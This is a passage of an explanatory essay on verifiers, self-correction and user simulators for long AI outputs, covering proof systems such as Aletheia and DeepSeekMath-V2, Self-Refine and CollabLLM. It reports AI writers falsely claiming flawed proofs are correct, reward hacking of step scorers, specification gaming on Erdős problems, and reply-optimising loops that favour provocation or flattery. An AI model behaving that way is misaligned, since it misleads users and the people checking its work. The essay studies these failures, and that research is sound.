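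Those lengths are hard to reconcile with the idea that small errors inevitably ruin long outputs. If one uncorrected error ruined the whole output, a model would need an error rate below one in a million to produce a million good tokens even half the time. Some of the tokens probably come from parallel attempts, but the models must also be correcting many of their own mistakes.

A correct proof can still be badly written. One of the 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, says the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. The paper uses earlier results without explaining why they apply, and many of its citations are irrelevant. When she asked Astra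 for two basic claims about one part of the construction, it had to assemble them from all over the paper.

The proof has a Lean certificate, so its argument is logically valid, but the paper doesn't explain it the way a mathematician would want. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the later manuscripts, including the one on local smoothing, as a form of "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. A reward for correct proofs would encourage a model to write proofs that are valid but poorly explained, much as rewarding correctness led to R1-Zero's unreadable solutions. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it graded the model's proofs in training.

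### What the proofs can't tell us about base models

OpenAI has publicly described the training in fairly general terms. Its *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, and that the summary's description of the training data also applies to later releases, which should include 6.2. Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPU chips, but not how it divided them between prediction and reinforcement learning.

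Reinforcement learning was a large part of Astra's training. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for Astra's models to practise on. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI delayed some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions while it tightened security.

The network's design may also have changed. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers more than once to fit more computation into each step. OpenAI's Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in current leading models, Astra included, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that figure is right, the models still have to write out long calculations, and extra depth can't explain much of the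 progress since 2023.

The proofs show that a system that writes one token at a time can produce research-level arguments that hold together from beginning to end, at least in mathematics. They don't show what the system would have learned from prediction alone, because every model known to have produced such results had extensive training after pretraining, and the successes come from a much larger number of attempts.

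A fair test would give the same problems to the same model from the end of pretraining, with the same token limit. Only the companies have those versions. If the base model failed completely, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might still be capable of every step, as in the 12-step proof. A more informative test would give it a finished proof with one lemma removed and measure how often it can supply the lemma. If it usually can, most of the mathematics came from prediction, and reinforcement learning taught the model to keep going through a long proof.

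## Can a second model check and revise a whole output?

A model has to choose the first token of a proof before the rest of the proof exists. A second model can read the whole finished draft and judge whether it is coherent. This supervisory model may be a different network or a new call to the network that wrote the draft. It scores the draft, rejects it or sends it back for revision. A verifier is a supervisory model, or an ordinary program, that judges whether an output is correct.

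Checking an output can be much easier than writing it. In the path-star puzzle, choosing the correct first node requires tracing a whole arm back from the goal. But a checker can reject the finished path 7 5 1 8 just by comparing its last node, 8, with the goal, 4. With two arms, a model that guesses the first node is right half the time. If it writes ten drafts and a program discards those that end in the wrong place, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

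This doesn't contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan, who said that such a program could only catch lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are common here because the puzzle contains one hard choice. If a task had 20 such choices in a row, only about one draft in a million would be right. Checking each choice as the model made it would reduce the work to about 40 guesses, but a checker given only "7 5" would have to trace the arm to find out where it leads, just as the writer would. Whether a checker helps therefore depends partly on how much of the draft it needs to detect an error easily.

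### Choosing the best of several drafts

In the simplest design, the writer produces several drafts, a verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems introduced in the same paper. They trained versions of GPT-3 to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem, and labelled each by whether its final answer was right. The verifier learned from those labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

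A 6-billion-parameter model paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution per problem. Adding the verifier improved results about as much as the researchers would have expected from making the model 30 times larger.

The verifier was also a language model, which started as a copy of the writer with a small addition that turned the output for one reserved token into a score. It scored solutions more accurately when it was also trained to predict their text. But a large writer with a small verifier did much better than a small writer with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that verifiers often relied on fairly rough cues.

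Accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more drafts, up to about 400, then fell. Among thousands of drafts, a few are wrong in ways that the verifier scores highly, and picking the top score selects those. One remedy was to let several top-ranked drafts vote on the answer. With 3,200 drafts, this worked best when about the top 30 voted.

### How many accepted drafts are right?

Instead of ranking drafts, a verifier can accept or reject each one. Suppose the writer's drafts are right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. Then:

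P(right | accepted) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%

The verifier more than doubles the accuracy. It accepts 41% of drafts, so the writer needs about 2.4 attempts on average to produce an accepted one. But further attempts can't raise accuracy above 66%, because each accepted draft has the same chance of being wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this ceiling holds however much computing power is available. A proof checker such as Lean has no such ceiling, because it doesn't accept invalid proofs.

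Generating new drafts until one passes can even lower accuracy, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the writer is right 55% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the other half. The average is still 30%, and if it writes one draft for each problem, 66% of the accepted drafts are right. If it keeps trying until every problem has an accepted draft, 85% of the accepted drafts are right on the easier half but only 19% on the harder half, for an average of 52%. Accepted drafts are therefore more likely to be right if the system gives up on some problems.

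Stroebl and colleagues found a similar problem in programming. They let models retry until their programs passed a standard set of tests, then ran a much larger set to see which programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. Some of these models would have done worse with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o did with one. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts themselves carried none.

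### When the verifier shares the writer's errors

The 20% in the example assumes that the verifier has its own view of the problem. Suppose instead that the writer and the verifier share some misconceptions, such as a false belief about when a theorem applies. The verifier will treat a draft that contains a shared error like a right one and accept it 90% of the time:

| Wrong drafts that contain a shared error | Wrong drafts accepted | Accepted drafts that are right |
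| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 66% |
| A quarter | 37.5% | 51% |
| Half | 55% | 41% |
| All | 90% | 30% |

In the bottom row, the verifier makes no practical difference. Adding more verifiers doesn't help much if they share the same errors. Two independent checks would raise the figure in the top row from 66% to 90%, since only 4% of wrong drafts would pass both. If half of the wrong drafts contain an error that both verifiers share with the writer, the second check raises the figure only from 41% to 45%.

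Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Models agreed more often if they had the same developer or architecture, and if both were accurate. A stronger verifier makes fewer errors, but the writer may make a larger share of them too.

Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on work that people had graded against written criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the people. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study couldn't separate the possible causes, which included overly literal reading, shared training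 and unwritten grading conventions.

### Scoring each step

A single score for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a verifier on individual steps. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers picked solutions that their current verifier rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each.

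The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies those estimates to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82. If one of the ten is at 0.3 instead, the score falls to 0.25, so a single doubtful step can give a low score to a solution that otherwise looks sound. Multiplying also penalises length, for the same reason that LeCun's formula predicts failure in long outputs. A sound solution with 40 steps at 0.98 scores only 0.45.

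The step-by-step verifier chose a right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, picking from as many as 1,860 solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two verifiers had different training data, but step-by-step labels also gave better results when the researchers repeated the comparison on smaller models with identical solutions.

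*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing step scorers typically fail on problems harder than those in the two standard sets, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that finding the first wrong step remains difficult.

A "good" step is also ambiguous, because it can mean a valid step or a promising one. A step can follow correctly from the earlier ones and still lead nowhere, like the first node of the wrong arm. A verifier can check validity from the steps already written, but to judge whether a step is promising it has to look ahead, which is the same problem that made the step hard to choose.

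### Critique and revision

If a 20-page draft has one faulty paragraph, throwing the draft away is wasteful. A supervisory model can write a critique instead, and the writer can use it to produce a new version. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for all three jobs. It wrote a draft, criticised it, and rewrote it with the critique and all earlier versions in view, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

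| Task | First draft | After revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Using up to 30 given words in a sentence | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making a program faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The first row shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred each version, so the model was grading revisions of its own work. Mathematics scores barely improved because the critic rarely noticed an error. ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" for 94% of the solutions. The models gained more than five points when an outside source told them whether the answer was wrong.

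Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that revision without outside information made reasoning worse. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the known answers to decide when to stop, which protected right answers from revision. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K with that help, but fell to 74.7% without it.

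Revision can easily lower accuracy when most first drafts are already right. Suppose a model starts at 95.5% accuracy and revision fixes half of its wrong answers, a gain of about 2.3 points. Accuracy still falls overall if revision also spoils more than about 2.4% of the right answers. If a model started at 30% and revision fixed half of its wrong answers, accuracy would rise to 35% even if revision spoiled every right answer.

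Huang and colleagues also asked whether the extra computing could have been used more effectively. When several copies of a model debated a problem, producing nine responses in total, they got 83.0% right. A simple vote among nine separate responses got 88.2%. On the task with up to 30 given words, a clearer initial prompt scored 81.8% without revision, above the 67% that Madaan and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT after revision. Revising those better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of a critique may therefore come from giving the model information that the initial prompt should have included.

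Training can make models better at using feedback. In *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2024) used reinforcement learning to train Llama models on tasks with rules that a program could check, such as finishing a sentence in exactly four words, the last of them "first". After each failed attempt, the program returned a description of what was wrong. On the training tasks, Llama 3 had a success rate of 92.8%, compared with 87.6% for a version trained without feedback, although both received feedback during the test. On four other tasks, the trained model did only slightly better than the original, at 85.2% against 84.2%, though the researchers report a clearer gain on three harder ones.

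### Blindness to one's own errors

One reason for poor self-correction is that a model may have the knowledge to correct an error and still not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the beginning of the model's own answer, and let the model continue. For example, the user might state that 1 + 1 is 3, or the model's answer might already contain that statement. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

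blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that had no special training in long reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so in most cases the models could have made the correction.

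The training data probably explain much of this. In most of the ordinary instruction sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contained 30 such words in one set written by reasoning models and 170 in another. After training on just 5,306 examples of error correction, a model's blind spot shrank by 76%.

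These errors were planted, however, and the model wouldn't have made most of them. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the information to recognize the rest. So a fresh reading helps most with slips, and much less with mistakes that reflect what the model has learned.

### Can one next-token predictor correct another?

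A supervisory model can add something even if it is a next-token predictor, or the same network as the writer, because the two calls have different inputs. The writer chooses its first token from P(y₁ | problem), while the supervisory model estimates P("correct" | problem, y₁ … yₙ), given the whole draft. Training can produce a network that is good at judging a finished draft but bad at choosing the first token, and this would be easy to arrange in the path-star puzzle.

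Even a perfect predictor could improve on its own drafts in this way. A model that perfectly predicted marked homework would write wrong solutions as often as the students did, because it is trained to match them. It would also predict which solutions the teacher marked wrong. Using those predictions to choose among its drafts would produce better homework than the students handed in, without changing the network.

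The experiment by Lightman and colleagues comes close to this. The writer and the verifier both came from the base version of GPT-4, before any reinforcement learning. The verifier learned to predict the label for each step as a single token, with the ordinary next-token loss. So next-token training, human labels and a program that picked the highest score were enough to produce the 78.2%. The 800,000 labels were new information, though, so the result doesn't show how well a model could judge from internet text alone.

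### Trained verifiers for proofs

Proofs, which usually have no final answer to compare, are a harder test. In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, described a verifier that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians scored a set of sample proofs, and reinforcement learning rewarded the verifier for matching them:

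reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier can earn full reward under this rule by giving a bad proof a low score while inventing flaws. A model revising the proof from that critique would try to fix the wrong things. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. By the meta-verifier's own ratings, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

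The researchers then trained a writer model with the verifier's scores as its reward. When the writer had to produce a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment, so that honestly reporting an unsolved gap received a higher reward than falsely claiming success. After this training, more rounds of revision produced better proofs, and the writer's own scores were accurate enough to identify its best attempts.

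For the hardest problems, the system combined selection with revision. It began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. In each round, it took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

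Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system for research mathematics, can also go back and start again. Its verifier can accept a solution, send it to a reviser for minor fixes, or, if the solution is critically flawed, send the problem back to the writer (Google DeepMind, 2026). This is a coarse form of search with backtracking. A finer version would score every step, replace any step that scored badly, and return to an earlier point if all the alternatives failed. Either kind of search lets the system remove text, which plain generation can't do, and so makes it more likely to recover from an error.

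*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that Aletheia's verifier catches flaws the model missed while writing if it receives the final solution without the thinking that led to it. The paper suggests that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of thought may make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is. Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems, outperforming the same underlying model working alone with a similar or greater amount of compute. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, but over 82% of those answers were correct.

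Aletheia did far worse on open problems. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran it on 700 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and its verifier accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. We'd expect a low success rate when correct drafts are rare. If only 5% of drafts are correct, the verifier in the worked example accepts four wrong drafts for every correct one.

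Two newer versions did better on FirstProof, the set of ten research problems that OpenAI had also tried. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that both versions answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. Experts accepted four of one version's answers and five of the other's. The headline figure of six solved problems counts only the better answer to each, which the researchers chose using their own expertise. For one of the six, only five of seven experts accepted the proof. The other two thought it left out too much detail, although nobody found an outright error.

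*QED* (2026), an open-source system, gives the writer and the verifier separate contexts because sharing one led to circular reasoning. Using GPT-5.5, its verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. With so few cases, the true error rate among proofs it accepts could plausibly be as high as about 16%. The result also doesn't show how many good proofs the verifier rejected. Still, it is much better than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, and a strict verifier is useful to a mathematician who has time to read only a few proofs.

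### Revisions that do harm

A revision can introduce new errors, or fail to fix a problem that the critique correctly identified. Before Google DeepMind submitted its FirstProof answers, a further check marked one version's answer to the seventh problem as fixable. The system revised the answer, but experts still found it critically flawed. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that even ReVISE, a method that trains a model to verify its own work, can reach a point where self-refinement makes the output worse.

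A revision can also improve one quality of an output while making another worse. Madaan and colleagues saw this when models invented acronyms, since a new version might be easier to pronounce but less relevant. They had the model score each quality separately, then chose among all the versions instead of defaulting to the last. Keeping earlier drafts is an easy precaution for long outputs too, provided the system can identify the better draft.

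### Tasks with no clear standard

A verifier for an essay, a plan or a novel has no final answer to check against. It can still catch definite errors, such as a traveller who leaves a city they never reached. It is harder to judge whether an argument is persuasive or an ending is satisfying, and graders may disagree.

Toxtli and Li (2026), in *Supervisory Control Theory for LLM Revision*, tried to improve revision with a prompt based on a theory of how people oversee automated systems. They tested it on machine learning papers that had received reviews, and compared each model's revision with the human authors' own. The structured prompt produced revisions significantly closer to the authors' than two rounds of ordinary self-refinement with the same reviews. But a language model judge rated the quality of all the versions about equally. Without an independent standard of quality, the experiment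 can't show whether resembling the authors' revisions doesn't make a paper better or whether it does and the judge failed to detect it.

Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RPRA*, found that a language model graded answers better when it saw several models' answers to the same question together than when it saw each answer alone. This favours producing several drafts for the judge to compare, even when the user wants only one.

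The vaguer the standard, the easier it is for a writer model to score well without doing the task. If essays that cite many sources score well, the system will favour essays with many citations, whether or not the sources support the claims. Selecting among drafts encourages this to some extent, as the decline after 400 drafts showed, and training on a verifier's scores encourages it far more. According to *VeriGate* (2026), training writers directly on step scorers' output can lead to reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the scorer with a program that checks each step against fixed rules, which is harder to exploit but works only where someone can write the rules down.

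Even in mathematics, the standard for a good answer can be partly vague. Most of Aletheia's 50 correct but pointless answers to Erdős's questions came from interpreting the question in a way that made it easy. Feng and colleagues compare this with specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal wording of a task but misses its purpose. A verifier that interprets the question the same way will accept the answer, and so would a formal proof checker given that version of the question.

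### Cost and delay

DeepSeek's search wrote 4,096 analyses before it revised any proofs. That may be worthwhile for an olympiad problem but not for an email. A reviser needs the verifier's written reasons, but a verifier that outputs only a score costs much less to run, because a model can read existing tokens at far lower cost than it can write new ones.

The delay depends on the design. A system can write ten drafts at the same time, so choosing the best takes little longer than writing and checking one. Rounds of revision take longer because each has to wait for the one before it. A chatbot usually shows its answer as the model writes it, but if a second model has to approve the whole draft, the user sees nothing until the check is finished. A system can reduce the delay by checking only the outputs where a mistake would matter, or by showing the first draft immediately and correcting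 it later, though the user may act on the draft before it is corrected.

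## Can a checker anticipate how the user will respond?

An essay or a travel plan has no final answer that a verifier can check, but the person who asked for it will react to it. If a plan puts a budget traveller in expensive hotels, the traveller will probably reply "I said cheap". A model that predicts this reply can change the hotels before sending the plan.

The proposal works as a loop. The writer produces a complete draft. A user simulator, which is a model that predicts what a user would say or do next, reads the draft and writes several likely replies. The system gives each reply a value and averages the values to score the draft. If the score is too low, the writer revises the draft with the predicted replies in view, and the loop starts again. Otherwise the system sends the draft. The score is an expected value:

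score(draft) = Σ P(reply | conversation, draft) × value(reply)

Suppose the simulator writes ten replies to the travel plan. Three accept it, six complain about the price, and one asks how to get from Rome to Paris. If an acceptance scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, the draft averages 0.3, and the writer can use the other seven replies to see what to fix. It helps to sample several replies because a single one could have been an acceptance, which would not have revealed these problems.

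Predicting the user's reply is ordinary next-token prediction, because the reply is the text that follows the answer, but the model simulating the user has the whole draft answer as context.

Researchers have tested running this loop before each answer, which takes extra computation and makes the user wait. They have also tested using predicted replies only during training, as a reward, and letting the trained model answer in the usual way.

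### Checking each answer before sending it

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested the loop without the revision step. They trained classifiers on 3.1 million messages that people sent to BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. Given the conversation and the chatbot's latest message, a classifier predicted some property of the person's next reply, such as its length or mood. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 20 candidate messages, and the system kept the one predicted to get the best reply by that measure.

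Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with the original chatbot's. The second column gives the percentage of comparisons the chosen message won minus the percentage it lost. A language model labelled the messages for the last two columns.

| What the system tried to get from the user | Lead over the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
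| Any reply at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing messages that would get any reply made the chatbot more provocative, presumably because annoyed people answer. Aiming for joyful replies halved the controversial messages but raised off-topic questions from 3% to 8% of messages. Every row used the same method, so the differences come from what the system counted as a good reply.

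The idea of choosing a message by what it leads to is older than this work. Pang and colleagues cite a 2018 chatbot that learned to pick messages that would reveal the most about the other person, and a 2019 proposal to pick the message that leads to the most probable continuation of the conversation.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the full loop, including revision. It uses one model with 8 billion parameters, which can ask the user a question, submit its last draft, or write a new one. After writing a draft, the same model predicts the user's reply, which is checked against a fixed list of phrases to see whether it sounds dissatisfied. A question mark, or a word such as "wrong" or "instead", counts as dissatisfaction. If so, the model revises the draft, up to three times, before the user sees anything. It predicts only one reply to each draft,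 so it doesn't average over several possible reactions.

The researchers used a larger model as a simulated user. It replied to every draft the assistant wrote, including discarded ones, and the assistant learned to predict those replies with the ordinary next-token loss. At the same time, reinforcement learning rewarded the assistant for completing the task, with a small penalty for taking up the user's time.

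| | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no loop | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Loop, without training on replies | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Loop, with training on replies | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The mathematics score is the percentage of conversations in which the assistant gave a right answer within four rounds. The coding score is the percentage of tests passed, and the writing score measures overlap with a reference article. The standard errors are about 1.7, 3.1 and 0.5 points, respectively, so the gain from training on replies isn't decisive on any one score. But the gain appeared in all six comparisons that Zeng and colleagues ran, with and without the penalty for the user's time. Training on replies also reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

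A predicted reply can't supply facts that only the user has. If the request doesn't give a budget, the model can only guess what the user will say about the price, and a revision based on that guess may be worse than the first draft. The assistant should ask the user in such cases, so the system lets it. But when the researchers pushed it to ask more often, its scores fell on all three tasks, including from 79.6 to 72.6 in mathematics. Mathematics problems already contain everything needed to solve them, so there is little to ask about.

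All the users in these experiments were simulated, both in training and in testing. Whether the loop helps real people remains untested.

### Rewarding a response for what happens next

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known training method of this kind. The method scores a response by the conversation that follows it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback scores each response on its own, which favours an immediate answer over a useful question.

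For each response the model might give, the system simulates the next few turns. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It knows the user's goal, and its instructions tell it to copy the style of the earlier messages and behave as users typically do. The system scores each complete conversation and averages the results:

reward(response) = average over simulated conversations of [task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement]

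Task success compares the final product with a reference, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. The second term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into tokens. An ordinary model writes one immediately, but it also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. The simulated user objects, and the final program is still wrong. CollabLLM first asks how the program should work, and its final program passes every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness scored the ordinary model's response higher because it looked complete. A reward for immediate task success gave both responses zero, since one contained a faulty program and the other contained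 none. Only the simulated later turns showed that asking was clearly better.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and tested them with simulated users. These results are for the version trained on pairs of better and worse responses that it generated as training went on:

| | Document editing | Coding | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
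| Original model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is an average of relative gains over the middle row. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. Engagement scores rose much more, from 46 to 60 in mathematics and from 62 to 92 in document editing, but engagement was also part of the reward.

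The user study is stronger evidence. Each of 201 people wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. About 57% of its users rated their finished document at least 9 out of 10, against 39% for the original model. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", so looking several turns ahead may make a model agree less readily.

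It can also make a model ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

A cheaper method doesn't simulate a conversation at all. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) starts from a fixed list of things a user might say next, 30 of them positive ("That makes perfect sense!") and 30 negative ("That makes no sense!"). A language model computes how probable each one is after a given response:

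score = average log P(positive follow-up) − average log P(negative follow-up)

This score, computed from Llama 3's probabilities, identified the preferred response 66.4% of the time across eight benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training on written feedback raised its accuracy to 71.0%. A specialised reward model trained on about a million comparisons reached 76.3%.

Predicted approval is a poor signal unless the system also predicts disapproval. Using only the positive follow-ups cut accuracy from 66.4% to 54.7%. One likely reason is that some responses make any short remark more probable. Suppose the average log-probabilities are −10 for thanks and −14 for complaints after one draft, and −8 and −9 after a chattier draft. The chattier draft scores higher on thanks alone, but subtracting the complaint score from the thanks score gives 4 for the first draft and 1 for the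 chattier one.

### How closely do simulated users match real ones?

CollabLLM's simulated user was a general-purpose model instructed to play a role. Such models tend to be more cooperative and better organised than people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for the people who later use the assistant. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a role-playing model, and another had been trained on messages real users sent to ChatGPT.

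In a study modelled on CollabLLM's, 283 people wrote with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the realistic simulator 58.1% of the time.

This seems to conflict with CollabLLM's good results, which also came from a role-playing simulator. But the two studies used different assistants, training methods and rewards. CollabLLM's reward compared the final product with a reference, while Suh and colleagues had language models judge the conversations. Training with a reference may still work when the simulated user is unrealistic.

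The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator had learned to suit that simulator in particular. It scored 88.5 out of 100 there, almost the same as the other assistant's 88.7, but when both talked to the realistic simulator, it scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. Using a larger model as the realistic simulator produced a significantly better assistant, but using one as the role-playing simulator didn't.

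Even a realistic simulator may not predict a particular person's reply. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator to write replies that a judge couldn't tell from a real user's. People who saw a user's earlier messages and two possible replies mistook the simulated one for the real one 57% of the time for chat and 50% for Reddit. But when the simulator was tested on users from a dataset it hadn't trained on, its replies scored only 0.32 out of 1 for similarity in content to the users' real replies. A person could plausibly say many things, and the simulator's reply usually differed from the real one.

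A checker that simulates users' replies to a draft has to produce each kind of reply in the right proportion. Suppose 70% of users would accept a draft and 30% would object. If the simulator only produced accepting replies, each one would be believable, but the writer would never see the objection.

Most real replies also don't show clearly whether the user was satisfied. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label nearly 240,000 user messages from real conversations. About 14% criticised the assistant's previous answer, 1.3% praised it, and 85% did neither. A system that relied only on praise would therefore ignore nearly all the evidence. A neutral reply can follow a good answer or a bad one, since someone who gets an incomplete answer may just rephrase the request.

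Naous and colleagues therefore trained simulators to write a private reaction, including a rating from 1 to 5, before each reply. On 909 conversations that people had rated, the rank correlation between the simulators' ratings and the people's was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size. For role-playing models of the same sizes, it was 0.24 to 0.34. If ratings followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 would mean that the simulator ranked two random conversations the same way people did about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

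An accuracy near 64% may be good enough for training, where errors partly average out over many conversations. When Naous and colleagues used the ratings as a reward, the share of requirements that a small assistant met on a set of real requests rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Using a separate judge model for the reward gave about the same result but took more than twice the computation. But a check before sending has to be right about one draft for one person, and 64% accuracy is a weak basis for rejecting that draft.

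### Thanks or a solved problem

Better simulators would not solve the main problem with the proposal. A tenant wants a landlord to return a deposit and asks whether a letter is good enough. The letter doesn't state the amount owed, and it cites a law that doesn't apply. Draft A praises the letter's firm tone and corrects two commas. Draft B says the letter won't work yet, explains both faults and offers a corrected version. Suppose the predictions are:

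| | Draft A | Draft B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the tenant replies with thanks | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the tenant gets the deposit back | 20% | 60% |

A system that scores drafts by predicted thanks will send A, the flattering draft, even if the predictions in the table are perfectly accurate. One that scores them by whether they solve the problem will send B. A system that combines the two scores, with a weight of 1 − w on the first row and w on the second, will send B only when 0.4w is greater than 0.3(1 − w), which requires w to be above about 0.43.

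Revision can make this worse. The predicted replies to B might include "I worked really hard on this". If the writer softens the draft until such replies disappear, the draft may no longer mention the two faults.

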